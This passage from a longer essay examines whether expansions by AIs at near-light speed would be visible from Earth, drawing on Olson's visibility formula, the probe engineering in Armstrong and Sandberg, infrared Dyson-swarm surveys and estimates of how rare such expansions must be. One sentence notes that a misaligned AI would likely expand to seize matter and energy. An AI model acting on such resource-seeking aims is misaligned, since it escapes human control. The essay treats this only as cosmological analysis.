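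The middle column is relevant on either view. A civilization can live inside an observation window and see an expansion coming, so our sky was not guaranteed to be empty. With three expansions expected, the empty sky is strong evidence against the hypothesis at an expansion speed of 0.5c, but hardly any evidence at 0.99c.

Our date and location are also evidence. Expansions prevent later civilizations from arising, which changes when a typical human-stage civilization should appear. If expansions took only the large galaxies, for example, most of the remaining civilizations would be in small ones. Our galaxy is large, with about a thousand times as many stars as the average galaxy by Hanson and colleagues' count.

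If *N* were only about 35, AIs expanding at exactly the speed of light would take over all but one part in 10¹⁵ of the universe. Astronomers in the remainder would still see natural stars and galaxies in every direction, because the light from each expansion arrives together with the expansion itself. No telescope could show them that AIs exist. But a universe without AIs would have room for such astronomers in up to 10¹⁵ times as many places. If our existence is evidence about how common expansions are, it counts against the universe full of AIs by about that factor. If it is not, we should expect to see the same sky in either universe, and only our date and location could help us tell which one we live in.

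## How close to light speed must the expansion be?

Expansions at any speed below light speed would show up in our sky if there were enough of them. At 0.99c, a civilization that no expansion has reached has a 91% chance of seeing none if we would expect three to begin in its past light cone, but only a 5% chance if we would expect a hundred. The speed the selection reply needs therefore depends on how common expansions are. The most convenient measure of that is the filled fraction *h*, the share of the universe's volume that expansions have already reached.

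### The chance of seeing at least one

A formula in Olson's back-of-the-envelope paper gives the chance that we can see an expansion, using only the filled fraction and the speed.

With *N* expansions expected to begin at random in our past light cone, the chance that none has reached us is, as before, exp(−*v*³*N*), and the chance that an untouched civilization sees none is exp(−(1 − *v*³)*N*). The first chance is the same for any other place in the universe, which makes it the share of the universe that is still untouched:

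1 − *h* = exp(−*v*³*N*).

It follows that *N* = −ln(1 − *h*)/*v*³. Putting this into the second expression gives the chance that at least one expansion is visible:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^(1/*v*³ − 1).

If expansions have filled half the universe at a speed of 0.5c, an untouched civilization would have about a 99% chance of seeing one. The chance of seeing none is 0.5^(1/*v*³ − 1), where *v* is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed, which gives 0.5⁷, or less than 1%.

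| Expansion speed | 10% filled | 50% filled | 90% filled | 99% filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 52% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.75c | 13% | 61% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 0.9c | 4% | 23% | 58% | 82% |
| 0.99c | 0.3% | 2% | 7% | 13% |

The formula no longer depends on the age or growth of the universe, or on when civilizations tend to appear. As Olson notes, it holds for any civilization like ours at any time in cosmic history.

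One can also turn the formula round and ask how fast expansions must be for an empty sky to be the normal result.

| Filled fraction | Speed at which an empty sky is as likely as not | Speed at which an empty sky is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51c | 0.88c |
| 50% | 0.79c | 0.98c |
| 90% | 0.92c | 0.993c |
| 99% | 0.95c | 0.996c |

If the reply only has to show that an empty sky would be no great surprise, speeds of 0.8c or 0.9c are often enough (middle column). To show that we should expect an empty sky, it needs the speeds in the last column, which are at least 0.98c in a universe that is half full or more. At 0.99c, expansions could fill all but one part in seven billion of the universe before a civilization in the remainder had an even chance of seeing one.

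Rarity, like high speed, makes us less likely to see an expansion. In the half-filled universe with expansions at 0.75c, the chance of seeing one is 61%. If expansions began a tenth as often, they would fill 7% of the universe and the chance would be 9%. Olson concludes that we should expect to see nothing unless expansions both begin nearly as often as our own existence allows and travel fairly slowly. High speed matters to the selection reply because the reply is meant to cover cases where expansions are common.

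### Olson's 81 scenarios

Nobody can measure the filled fraction directly, but the date when we appeared limits it. If expansions fill the universe quickly, most human-stage civilizations must appear before that happens, and one that appears 13.75 billion years after the Big Bang is late compared with most. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson chose a value for how late we are, then searched numerically for the appearance rate that would produce that value.

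The scenarios combine nine expansion speeds, from 0.1c to 0.9c, with three assumptions about our date (average, one standard deviation late or two standard deviations late) and three models of cosmic history. The baseline model ties the start of expansions to the number of Earth-like planets that formed between 4.5 and 6 billion years earlier. The second model adds disasters such as gamma-ray bursts, explosions that can strip planets of their ozone, and assumes that a planet needs 200 million years without one before it can produce advanced life. The third makes such disasters far more common in the past than the evidence suggests, to test how much the answer changes.

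These are the numbers of visible expansions that Olson expects when the disasters follow the observed rate of gamma-ray bursts:

| Expansion speed | We are average | One standard deviation late | Two standard deviations late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 57 | 520 | 1,800 |
| 0.3c | 2.1 | 19 | 67 |
| 0.5c | 0.40 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 0.7c | 0.11 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.9c | 0.021 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

With the other two models included, the expected number ranges from 35 to 2,600 at 0.1c and from 0.24 to 18 at 0.5c. At 0.9c it is below one in every case, ranging from 0.013 to 0.95.

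Faster expansion lowers these numbers by narrowing the gap between the cones and by requiring expansions to be rarer. An expansion that is nine times as fast fills 729 times the volume in the same time, so for us to be equally late in both universes, the fast expansions must begin 1/729 as often. Each column of the table therefore has the same filled fraction at every speed. From left to right, the fractions are about 6%, 40% and 84%. All 81 results amount to applying the visibility formula at nine filled fractions, ranging from about 3% to about 92%.

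An expected number of visible expansions below one can be weak support for the selection reply. If the number is 0.95, the chance of seeing at least one is 61%, so an empty sky would be the less likely outcome. If it is 0.013, the chance is about 1%. Olson ran no scenario above 0.9c, but the same calculation for 0.99c gives a chance of about 8% even in the fullest of the nine universes.

### The speed that Hanson's group infers

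Hanson and colleagues address the same question with a computer model. In the model, the chance that an expansion has begun in a given region grows as a power of time, because evolution must first complete several improbable steps. Their middle estimate of that power is six, and their plausible range is three to twelve. With these values, expansions hold on average between a third and a half of the universe when a new civilization appears.

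For each combination of power and speed, they counted the civilizations that see no expansion when they appear and divided by the number that see at least one. Speeds below about a third of light speed gave very low ratios, especially when the power was high. At 0.5c and a power of six, at least three quarters of new civilizations already see an expansion. The selection effect makes an empty sky the more likely result only when the speed is within about 25% of light speed. Olson's formula gives the same threshold, with a 50% chance of seeing an expansion at 0.75c in a universe that is 40% full.

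We see no expansions in our sky, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that any expansions move at more than half the speed of light. They add that an empty sky is also evidence that we are early, since early civilizations have fewer expansions to see, but they find that this does not weaken the case for high speed. The inference assumes that we would have noticed an expansion. If the changes an expansion makes are subtle, we can't infer anything about its speed from not seeing it.

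### A circle to avoid

This speed estimate is of little use to the selection reply. Hanson and colleagues assume that expansions are common and infer from the empty sky that they must be fast. Using that speed to explain the empty sky would be circular without a separate reason to expect fast expansion. Hanson and colleagues avoid this circularity because they infer that expansions are common from how early humanity appeared, and use the empty sky only to estimate speed.

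Suppose expansions fill half the universe, and before looking at the sky you think they are equally likely to travel at 0.5c or 0.99c. The chance of an empty sky is then 49%, nearly all of it from the fast case. If you look and see nothing, you should become 99% sure that expansions, if they exist, travel at 0.99c. You should also halve the odds that they exist at all, because an empty sky is certain in a universe without them.

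Suppose instead that you had given 0.99c only one chance in a hundred. Seeing an empty sky would still raise that to better than even. But the chance of an empty sky if expansions exist would have been less than 2%, so the odds that they exist would fall by a factor of 57. In both cases, the empty sky is evidence for fast expansions over slow ones. The idea of a half-filled universe loses little probability only if high speed was plausible beforehand.

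People who accept the self-indication assumption can learn even less from the sky. Olson and Ord treat the expansion speed as unknown and ask how this assumption should change our estimate of it. The assumption favours slow expansions because they leave more room for observers like us. It divides the probability of each speed by *v*³, so if 0.1c and 0.9c start out equally likely, 0.1c ends up 729 times as likely. Olson and Ord regard this as a prediction about technology, which humanity could refute by building much faster spacecraft.

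A search that finds nothing moves the estimate back towards higher speeds. Under the self-indication assumption, the chance that we see no expansion is *v*³, so a perfect search that finds nothing multiplies the probability of each speed by *v*³. This exactly cancels the earlier shift and returns the estimate to whatever engineering had suggested.

### What the engineering allows

A body of mass *m* moving at a fraction *v* of light speed has a kinetic energy of (*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²). That is 0.155 times *mc*² at 0.5c, 1.29 times at 0.9c and 6.09 times at 0.99c. One kilogram at 0.99c has a kinetic energy of 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. Reiss and Feng put humanity's present power capacity at around 10¹³ watts, so supplying that energy would take all of our capacity for about fifteen hours. Adding another nine to the speed, from 0.99c to 0.999c or from 0.999c to 0.9999c, a little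 more than triples the kinetic energy.

These amounts are small compared with a star's output. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked what it would take to send probes to every galaxy that a civilization like ours could ever reach. They allowed only machines that known physics permits, and they assumed that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does and automate any task they can do themselves. An acorn weighs a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed 30 grams for a machine that could land on an asteroid, copy itself and then build anything else. As an upper limit, they used a 500-tonne design from 1980.

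In their plan, machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to mine the planet and put solar collectors into orbit around the sun, which then power more mining. If turning rock into working collectors takes five years, the machines use up Mercury in 31 years, with most of the mass going in the last four. The collectors then power fixed launchers, such as coilguns, which accelerate the probes with magnetic coils. Probes launched this way carry no fuel for acceleration.

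It does carry fuel for slowing down, and this is where speed becomes expensive. The launch mass of a probe that brakes by rocket is the mass it delivers multiplied by exp(artanh(*v*)/*u*), where *u* is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg put *u* at about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for nuclear fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. To deliver 30 grams, a probe would need these launch masses:

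| Braking rocket | From 0.5c | From 0.8c | From 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 31 tonnes | 32 million tonnes | 2.9 × 10²⁴ tonnes |
| Fusion | 20 kilograms | 14 tonnes | 1.3 billion tonnes |
| Antimatter | 0.08 kilograms | 0.2 kilograms | 3.2 kilograms |

The fission probe in the last column would weigh about one and a half times as much as Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore matched fission with 0.5c, fusion with 0.8c and antimatter with 0.99c. Fusion needs the most energy of the three. The collectors would have to run for six hours to fire two probes at each of the 760 million galaxies within reach at 0.8c, and this figure gave the paper its title. With 500-tonne machines instead of 30-gram ones, the launches would take between about 900 and 11,000 years, depending on the rocket, which is still very little time on a cosmic scale.

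So energy is not the obstacle, but the engineering case is strongest for 0.5c, which is too slow for the selection reply to work unless expansions are rare. The case for 0.99c depends on antimatter rockets, which Armstrong and Sandberg rank as the most speculative of the rockets they consider, or on a way of braking without rockets. They mention magnetic sails, which would brake by pushing against the target galaxy's magnetic field, but leave them out to keep the calculation conservative. A sail that worked at 0.99c would remove most of the difficulty.

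The Bussard ramjet, another option, looks worse now than it did in 2013. A ramjet would collect thin gas for fuel along its way, and Reiss and Feng cite a recent study suggesting that not even a civilization with the full power of a star could build one. They are more hopeful about pushing a vessel with an outside beam, which avoids the limits of rockets. Particle accelerators already bring protons far closer to light speed than 0.99c, though Reiss and Feng leave open whether anyone could do the same with larger objects. Stopping also remains a problem, since the first vessel to reach a galaxy would have no beam there to slow it down.

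Armstrong and Sandberg named rocket efficiency and the amount of dust in space as the weakest parts of their design. Their fission rocket uses 90% of the energy the fuel could theoretically release. If it used half as much, the launch mass at 0.5c would rise from 31 tonnes to about 9,000 tonnes.

Dust matters most at high speed. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade, about 800 kilojoules. At 0.99c, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with that much energy. Their probe has no shield and folds up so that its front measures one square centimetre. At that speed it has about a 1 in 31 chance of reaching the most distant galaxies within reach, so they send 40 probes to each, whereas two per galaxy are enough at 0.8c or less.

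A probe's chance of getting through falls exponentially with both the distance and the density of the dust. If space held ten times as much large-grained dust, reaching each of the farthest galaxies would take hundreds of trillions of probes. Armstrong and Sandberg say it would then be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes ours. But their own formula gives only about 13 probes for a trip of a billion light years, even with that much dust.

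Matter is much denser inside a galaxy, so they doubt that probes could start such a journey directly from the sun. They suggest launching from stations about ten thousand light years outside the Milky Way. Larger obstacles are rarer but far more destructive. Reiss and Feng, writing about much faster vessels, warn that an enemy could scatter heavy objects in their path. At 0.99c, a one-kilogram rock would strike with the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice that of the largest bomb ever tested.

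Armstrong and Sandberg thought their result made the silence more puzzling. Probes that set out five billion years ago could have reached us from 77 million galaxies at 0.5c and from 388 million at 0.99c, yet none has. A faster expansion is harder to see coming, but it could also have reached us by now from more places. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) similarly argues that, if travel between galaxies is practical, there is at most about one technological civilization per hundred galaxies like ours. The only alternative it allows is that nobody can rebuild an intelligent being from digital data.

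### Probe speed and frontier speed

The *v* in the visibility formula is the frontier's average speed, including stops, so it can be much lower than the speed of the probes. If probes travel *d* light years per hop at speed *u* and stop for *s* years after each hop, the frontier advances at *d*/(*d*/*u* + *s*).

Suppose machines fly from star to star at 0.99c, ten light years at a time, and spend ten years at each star building the next generation. Each flight takes 10.1 years and each stop another 10, so the frontier moves at about 0.5c. Now suppose they fly ten million light years from one galaxy to the next at the same speed and stop for 100,000 years. Each stop adds only 1% to a flight of 10.1 million years, so the frontier moves at 0.98c.

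A slow advance within each galaxy therefore barely slows expansion between galaxies, as long as some probes leave for the next galaxy before the others have finished with the current one. A slow advance matters more if the AI starts in the Milky Way, because even with excellent probes it might approach us at half the speed of light and be visible for tens of thousands of years.

Frontiers also lose time because galaxies do not lie in straight lines. Olson tested this on a simulated map of the universe with 44,215 galaxies, all within half a billion light years of a home galaxy. Probes could travel at most 60 million light years in one jump. The shortest route to a galaxy was on average 1.011 times the straight-line distance.

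An extra 1.1% is negligible for most of Olson's purposes, but it matters for the selection reply, because with jumps of this length even probes travelling at light speed would give a frontier of only 0.989c. Probes at 0.99c that also stop for 100,000 years after every ten million light years would give about 0.97c. This slower frontier raises the chance of seeing an expansion from 2% to 6% in a half-filled universe, and from 7% to 20% in one that is 90% full.

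Armstrong and Sandberg's plan avoids both the stops and the detours by sending probes from the home system directly to every galaxy within reach. But these probes cannot regain lost speed on the way. One that left at 0.99c from a galaxy now five billion light years away would reach us at about 0.98c. Longer flights also lose more probes to dust, while a frontier that stops often can replace them.

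### Would every expansion meet the same limit?

The formulas use a single speed for all expansions, an assumption Olson defends. Engineers were already working on interstellar probes for 0.2c when he was writing, but no amount of energy could bring a probe to light speed. He argues that the difficulty of going faster must therefore rise sharply within a fairly narrow range of speeds between the two. Physics is the same everywhere, so every mature civilization would face about the same practical limit, and those that want as many resources as possible would travel close to it.

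The argument makes it plausible that civilizations share a common speed limit, but it doesn't show what that limit is. Energy alone would not hold a civilization at 0.9c, because reaching 0.99c takes less than five times as much energy, which anyone who commands a star can supply. Braking and dust seem more likely to set the limit. If nobody can build anything better than a fission rocket, expansions everywhere may stay near 0.5c, in which case we would probably see them if they were common. If magnetic sails work, expansion at 0.99c may be ordinary.

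A difference in expansion speed that is small in engineering terms can greatly change what astronomers are likely to see. In a half-filled universe, an untouched civilization has a 23% chance of seeing an expansion if expansions travel at 0.9c, but a 2% chance if they travel at 0.99c, which is only a tenth faster.

Some expansions may also stay well below light speed. Olson warned that a mixture of rare fast expansions and common slow ones could substantially change the results of the 81 scenarios. Even a few slow ones would make a difference. Suppose that expansions at 0.99c have filled half the universe, and that for every ten of them, one more starts at 0.5c. If we ignore the slow expansions that faster ones would have prevented, the chance of seeing at least one expansion rises from 2% to about 8%, and about three quarters of the visible expansions would be slow.

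## Would we recognise an expanding AI, and has anyone looked?

Light from an expansion is evidence of it only if someone examines that light and can tell that the galaxies it comes from are not natural. So far, we have calculated every probability as if the light's arrival were enough to make an expansion visible.

### What an expansion would change

The energy that an AI takes from a star ends up as heat, and its machines would keep getting hotter unless they radiated that heat into space. Machines at about room temperature (300 kelvin) would radiate mainly in the mid-infrared, at wavelengths around 10 micrometres, about twenty times longer than visible light. If an AI surrounded a galaxy's stars with collectors, the galaxy would lose visible light and gain about as much power in the infrared. Astronomers call a swarm of collectors around a star a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman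 Dyson, who pointed out this waste heat in 1960.

Interstellar dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so it causes many false alarms. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish dust from artificial starlight collectors. Dust blocks blue light more than red, so it reddens the light of glowing hydrogen gas. Collectors around the stars catch starlight before it reaches the gas, and they don't change the colour of the gas's light. A galaxy with a strong infrared glow and little reddening would therefore deserve a closer look.

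Missing starlight is another clue, and it does not depend on how warm the machines are. Spiral galaxies that rotate faster are normally brighter, so one that is much too dim for its rotation may contain stars whose light is being blocked.

An expansion between galaxies would also leave a pattern across many galaxies. Olson expects a cluster of altered galaxies with a moving boundary. A sphere with a radius of 100 million light years contains about 8,500 galaxies, by the count that Hanson and colleagues use. Dust can explain one odd galaxy, but it would not easily explain why thousands of neighbours of every type had changed while those just beyond a round border had not. The border should be fairly sharp, because galaxies would not stay half-altered for long. Curtis and colleagues note that even settlers moving at a thousandth of light speed would cross a galaxy in about 100 million years,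 and near-light-speed probes could do it far sooner.

### What the surveys rule out

The largest infrared search used WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths. The search was for Type III civilizations, which control about as much power as all the stars in a galaxy emit. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) described how to convert infrared brightness into a limit on a civilization's energy supply, and concluded that Type III civilizations are very rare in the local universe.

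*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) examined the reddest of about 100,000 galaxies near enough for WISE to show as more than points. The team treated each galaxy as if it contained only old stars and alien machines, so any glow from dust counted as waste heat. Even so, no galaxy appeared to turn more than 85% of its starlight into heat. Fifty had enough infrared light to allow more than 50%, but the team thought these were probably natural galaxies forming many stars. The only earlier search of this kind in a refereed journal, by James Annis in 1999, covered 163 galaxies and set a limit of 75%.

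These limits are loose because an ordinary galaxy would resemble a dusty one if an AI took half its light. Two papers from 2026 tried to set tighter limits. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) set an upper limit on the waste heat of 19,617 galaxies, typically about 280 million light years away. They conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be emitting waste heat at 300 kelvin equal to 21% or more of the Milky Way's starlight.

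That figure is too strict because it is based only on galaxies whose infrared light is too faint to include that much waste heat. About 980 others in the sample are bright enough to include it, and any galaxy full of machines would be among them. The measurements therefore rule out that much waste heat from machines in 95% of the sample, and in the rest only if the infrared light is natural. Curtis and colleagues add that the method can set limits but could never detect a swarm. It also leaves out galaxies with the infrared colours of starbursts or active black holes, and a galaxy full of machines might have the same colours.

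Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies, but in much more detail. They combined brightness measurements in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared, and modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together. To test the method, they added to the data simulated swarms that captured between 1% and 50% of the starlight. In elliptical galaxies, they detected half of the swarms that captured 4–5% of the light. In spiral galaxies, which usually have more dust, swarms had to capture about 20% of the light before the method detected half of them.

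None of the 129 real galaxies showed a swarm. Because the sample is so small, up to 2.6% of similar galaxies could still have swarms that capture a quarter of their light, and up to 14.6% could have swarms that capture 5%. Galaxies where a black hole heats the surrounding dust were the hardest cases. For one of them, M77, the team used a model that allowed for a swarm and estimated that it captured 18% of the starlight, but a model with only a black hole and dust explained the data equally well. When the team left out the galaxy's centre, the estimate fell to 10%, with an uncertainty range that extended almost to zero.

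Waste heat could also be much colder than 300 kelvin, since an engine gets more work out of starlight if it discards its heat at a lower temperature. The limits set by Curtis and colleagues apply only above 100 kelvin. They describe a 2016 search by the astronomer Brian Lacki for the extreme case, a galaxy inside an opaque screen barely warmer than the background radiation of space. Lacki found none in data from the Planck satellite, which covered about three million galaxies and could have revealed a screened galaxy like the Milky Way up to 2.3 billion light years away. Between these two temperature ranges, waste heat could be mistaken for ordinary cold dust.

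Radio searches test for broadcasts instead. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) puts the maximum number of extremely powerful narrow-band beacons at roughly one per million galaxies. This tightly limits how common broadcasting civilizations can be, but an AI could convert a galaxy without broadcasting anything.

### Why nearby galaxies tell us little about fast expansions

An expansion whose near edge we see *R* light years away will arrive in *R*(1 − *v*)/*v* years, by the formula for the observation window. A survey that covers distances up to 300 million light years can therefore find an expansion at 0.99c only if the expansion will arrive within the next 3 million years. At 0.9c the limit is 33 million years, and at 0.5c it is 300 million.

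If expansions reach an untouched galaxy about once every billion years on average, a perfect survey to that distance would have a 26% chance of finding one that spreads at 0.5c, but only a 0.3% chance at 0.99c. So even if all of the 100,000 nearby galaxies are natural, we learn almost nothing from this about expansions near light speed.

Olson calculated how far one would have to look to expect to see one expansion. These are the distances, in billions of light years, for the model in which dangers to life follow the observed rate of gamma-ray bursts:

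| Expansion speed | We are average | One standard deviation late | Two standard deviations late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.3c | 3.4 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.5c | none | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| 0.7c | none | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.9c | none | none | none |

"None" means we should expect to see fewer than one expansion however far we look. Olson thinks existing surveys, if thorough enough, have probably ruled out the slow expansions in the last column. Astronomers would need to look billions of light years away for the faster ones. Most of the expansions that a limited survey could find would have begun outside its range and grown into it.

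The nearby surveys are better evidence about civilizations that fill one galaxy and stop, since a narrow observation window does not hide them. The surveys found no civilization using over 85% of its galaxy's starlight among 100,000 galaxies, so at most about three galaxies in 100,000 are likely to contain one.

### A quiet expansion

Perhaps advanced machines do not use energy on this scale. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers civilizations whose AI can maintain and extend an industry beyond the home planet with little help. Ivliev argues that expansion then takes so few resources and is so useful that at least some of them would attempt it. A ten-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. By launching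 one probe a year, a civilization could send one to each of the 10,000 nearest stars within 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

Ivliev expects such an expansion to be hard to see because its purpose would be to preserve life and knowledge, observe other worlds and keep backups. These tasks would need little of a star's light. The probes could be small and hibernate for long periods. They would make their own decisions and rarely send signals. A careful AI might leave planets with life alone, and it would limit how much the probes copy themselves because runaway replication would be dangerous. Ivliev concludes that the lack of a visible frontier is only weak evidence that nobody is expanding.

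However, every expansion would have to be quiet. Ivliev uses the same kind of argument against the idea that all advanced civilizations stay at home. They need not share the same values, and over millions of years a single exception could spread through a large region. Similarly, a single AI that used as much energy as it could might produce the waste heat that the others avoid. Misaligned AI is a particularly likely exception because it is usually expected to expand in order to use more matter and energy.

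Ivliev's preferred explanation for Fermi silence is that no civilization capable of sending probes arose near enough, because few survive long enough to build this kind of industry. This is the "filter" in the paper's title. Ivliev does not rely on quietness to explain the silence, because even sparse probes should have reached the solar system by now if an old civilization within range had sent them out.

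These probes would also leave young civilizations alive, so there would be no selection effect. We would have to search for the probes themselves, for instance on the Moon or among the asteroids. Few people have done so, and a small, inactive probe would be easy to miss.

### A thorough expansion that looks natural

Hanson and colleagues consider a version that keeps the selection effect, in which an expansion takes over every galaxy it reaches and prevents new civilizations from arising there, but changes the galaxies too subtly for us to have noticed. If we would still recognise such a change from inside one of these galaxies, their model holds except for its estimate of expansion speed.

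An AI could use most of a galaxy's stars without making the galaxy much dimmer. Curtis and colleagues discuss a 2019 proposal by Lacki based on the fact that a galaxy's brightest stars produce most of its light. Small, dim stars are far more numerous and last much longer, so they would suit anyone who wants a steady supply of energy. If an AI enclosed only these stars, the galaxy's colours would change, but a search for missing light could easily overlook the AI.

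Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers look for the borders of expansions, which would appear as long circular arcs. At 0.5c, the border of an average visible expansion would be about 96 degrees long, or 190 full moons side by side. At 0.99c, the average border would still be about 20 degrees long. If expansions are common, there should be more of these borders at slower expansion speeds.

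Astronomers could look for a border by comparing the average galaxy on each side. If galaxies of one type naturally vary by 20% in some property, the average of 8,500 of them has a random error of only about 0.2%. A change too small to notice in one galaxy might stand out in the average, although natural differences between regions would make the comparison harder. Astronomers would also need each galaxy's distance, because untouched galaxies would lie in front of the altered region and behind it.

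Even an expansion that is not subtle could go unnoticed. Galaxies a billion light years away are far too faint for the naked eye, and a region of dimmed galaxies would look ordinary, however much of the sky it covered, until someone mapped it in three dimensions. The infrared surveys examined galaxies one at a time and did not look for the borders of such regions. Curtis and colleagues plan to extend their method to about ten million galaxies, which might make such a search possible. But with the cruder data available for the whole sky, they would detect only 40% of the swarms that capture 15% of an elliptical galaxy's light, and 4% of those that capture the same share of a spiral galaxy's light.

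How much we can infer from the empty sky therefore depends on the share of expansions we would recognise. Suppose expansions have filled half the universe. If all of them are recognisable, the chance that an untouched civilization sees none is 0.5^(1/*v*³ − 1), as before. If only a share *r* are recognisable, the exponent becomes *r*(1/*v*³ − 1). This ignores the small correction for recognisable expansions that earlier, unrecognisable ones would have prevented.

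| Expansion speed | All recognisable | One in ten | One in a hundred | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 0.5c | 0.8% | 62% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.9c | 77% | 97% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 0.99c | 98% | 99.8% | almost 100% | 100% |

If we would recognise every expansion, the empty sky is strong evidence that expansions are either fast or rare. If they spread at 0.1c, so many would be in view that the evidence stays strong even if 99 in 100 are quiet. At 0.5c, the evidence is no longer strong if nine in ten are quiet.

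If we would not recognise any expanding AI, the sky would look empty to us however many there were and however fast they expanded. The selection reply would no longer depend on near-light speed, and the visibility objection that we should see the altered galaxies would no longer hold. We would be left with only the observation that no expansion has overrun us.

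## How rare must expansionist AI be?

Even if we could never see an expansion coming, we could still infer a limit on how often AIs begin to expand from the fact that no expansion has reached us. If expansions were common enough, they would leave hardly anywhere for observers like us to live. The limit is easiest to see in our own galaxy.

### The Milky Way

A frontier moving at 0.1c crosses the 100,000 light years of the Milky Way in a million years. The astronomer Michael Hart (1975) and the physicist Frank Tipler (1980) made this argument, with an estimate of about 650,000 years. Much slower probes would also have had time. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues simulated probes that travel at 30 kilometres per second, a speed our own spacecraft can reach. In their simulations, settlers still filled the galaxy within about a billion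 years, partly because drifting stars carried settlements with them.

Expansions could have begun long before that. Lineweaver calculated in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* that three quarters of Earth-like planets are older than Earth, and that the average one is 1.8 billion years older. According to *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* (2015), the Milky Way has about a billion Earth-like planets, and 80% of them formed before the solar system.

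Suppose an AI began to expand somewhere in the Milky Way at a random moment in the last two billion years. At 0.1c, it would be here by now unless it began within the last million years, so the chance that it has arrived is at least 99.95%. At 0.99c, the chance is at least 99.995%. A faster expansion gives less warning before it arrives, but at either speed such an AI would almost certainly have reached us long ago.

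A settled galaxy might still have gaps. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that gaps can last if settlements die out and suitable worlds are scarce. In one of their cases, 3% of star systems are suitable and a settlement lasts a million years. Earth then has roughly a one in ten chance of having had no settlers for at least the past million years, even though other parts of the galaxy are settled. But their settlers need a particular kind of world, while an expansionist AI can use any star with some rock around it. The AI is also less likely to die out.

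If nothing could travel between galaxies, a defender of the selection reply could fairly answer that we were bound to find ourselves in an untouched galaxy, however few there are. But Olson estimates in *Capturing the cosmos*, an essay for general readers, that fast self-copying probes from Earth would fill the Milky Way in less than a million years and the Local Group in 20 million. If most galaxies like ours produced an expansion, the Milky Way and thousands of its neighbours would all have to be exceptions for us to find our galaxy untouched.

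The selection reply can therefore explain why we see no AI approaching from a billion light years away, but not why the Milky Way is untouched. The only good explanation is that no expansion has begun here, so expansions must be rare.

### How the universe fills up

We can work out how rare expansionist AI must be from the probability that no expansion has reached a given galaxy by time *t*. We assume that expansions begin independently and at random places, and that each grows as a sphere at the same speed *v*.

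An expansion that began at an earlier time *t*′ has by now grown to a comoving radius of

*R* = *v* ∫ d*t*″/*a*(*t*″), taken from *t*′ to *t*,

where *a* is the scale factor. It has reached our galaxy only if it began within that distance. So the origins that matter at time *t*′ all lie inside a sphere around our galaxy, with a volume of *V* = (4π/3)*R*³. The sphere is larger for earlier times, because older expansions have had longer to travel.

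Now divide cosmic history into short intervals of length d*t*′. If expansions begin at a rate *f* per unit of volume and time, we should expect *fV* d*t*′ of them to begin inside the sphere during one interval. For a very short interval this is a tiny number, and the chance that none begins there is 1 − *fV* d*t*′. Our galaxy stays untouched only if this happens in every interval. Because the origins are independent, we can multiply the chances together, and the product of all these factors is the exponential that Olson uses for the untouched share of space:

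1 − *h* = e^(−*m*), with *m* = ∫ *f*(*t*′) *V*(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′.

Here *m* is the expected number of origins from which an expansion could have reached our galaxy by now. The result is the same for every galaxy, so *h* is again the filled fraction.

Paving stones in light rain follow the same rule. When an average of two drops has fallen on each stone, 14% of the stones are still dry, because others have caught three or four.

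The calculation includes some expansions that could never happen, because they would begin in places that an earlier expansion had already taken. Olson explains that these add nothing to the filled volume, because an imaginary expansion that begins inside a real one and moves at the same speed never gets outside it. The shortcut fails if speeds differ, because a fast imaginary expansion could get outside a slow real one.

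Olson took the formula from physicists who study phase transitions, such as water boiling into steam. Bubbles of steam appear at scattered points, then grow and merge until no liquid is left. Expansions fill space in the same pattern, with untouched galaxies in place of the liquid. The similarity is only geometrical, because an energy difference drives the walls of a physical bubble outwards, while an expansion moves at whatever speed its probes can reach.

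The formula shows how badly the selection reply fails if every galaxy produces expansions. Suppose each galaxy starts one expansion every billion years on average, each expansion spreads at only 0.1c, and none could start until a billion years ago. With one galaxy per cube of space 15 million light years on a side, *m* is about 330. Fewer than one galaxy in 10¹⁴⁰ would still be untouched, and the observable universe has only about 10¹¹ bright galaxies.

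### Kipping's model

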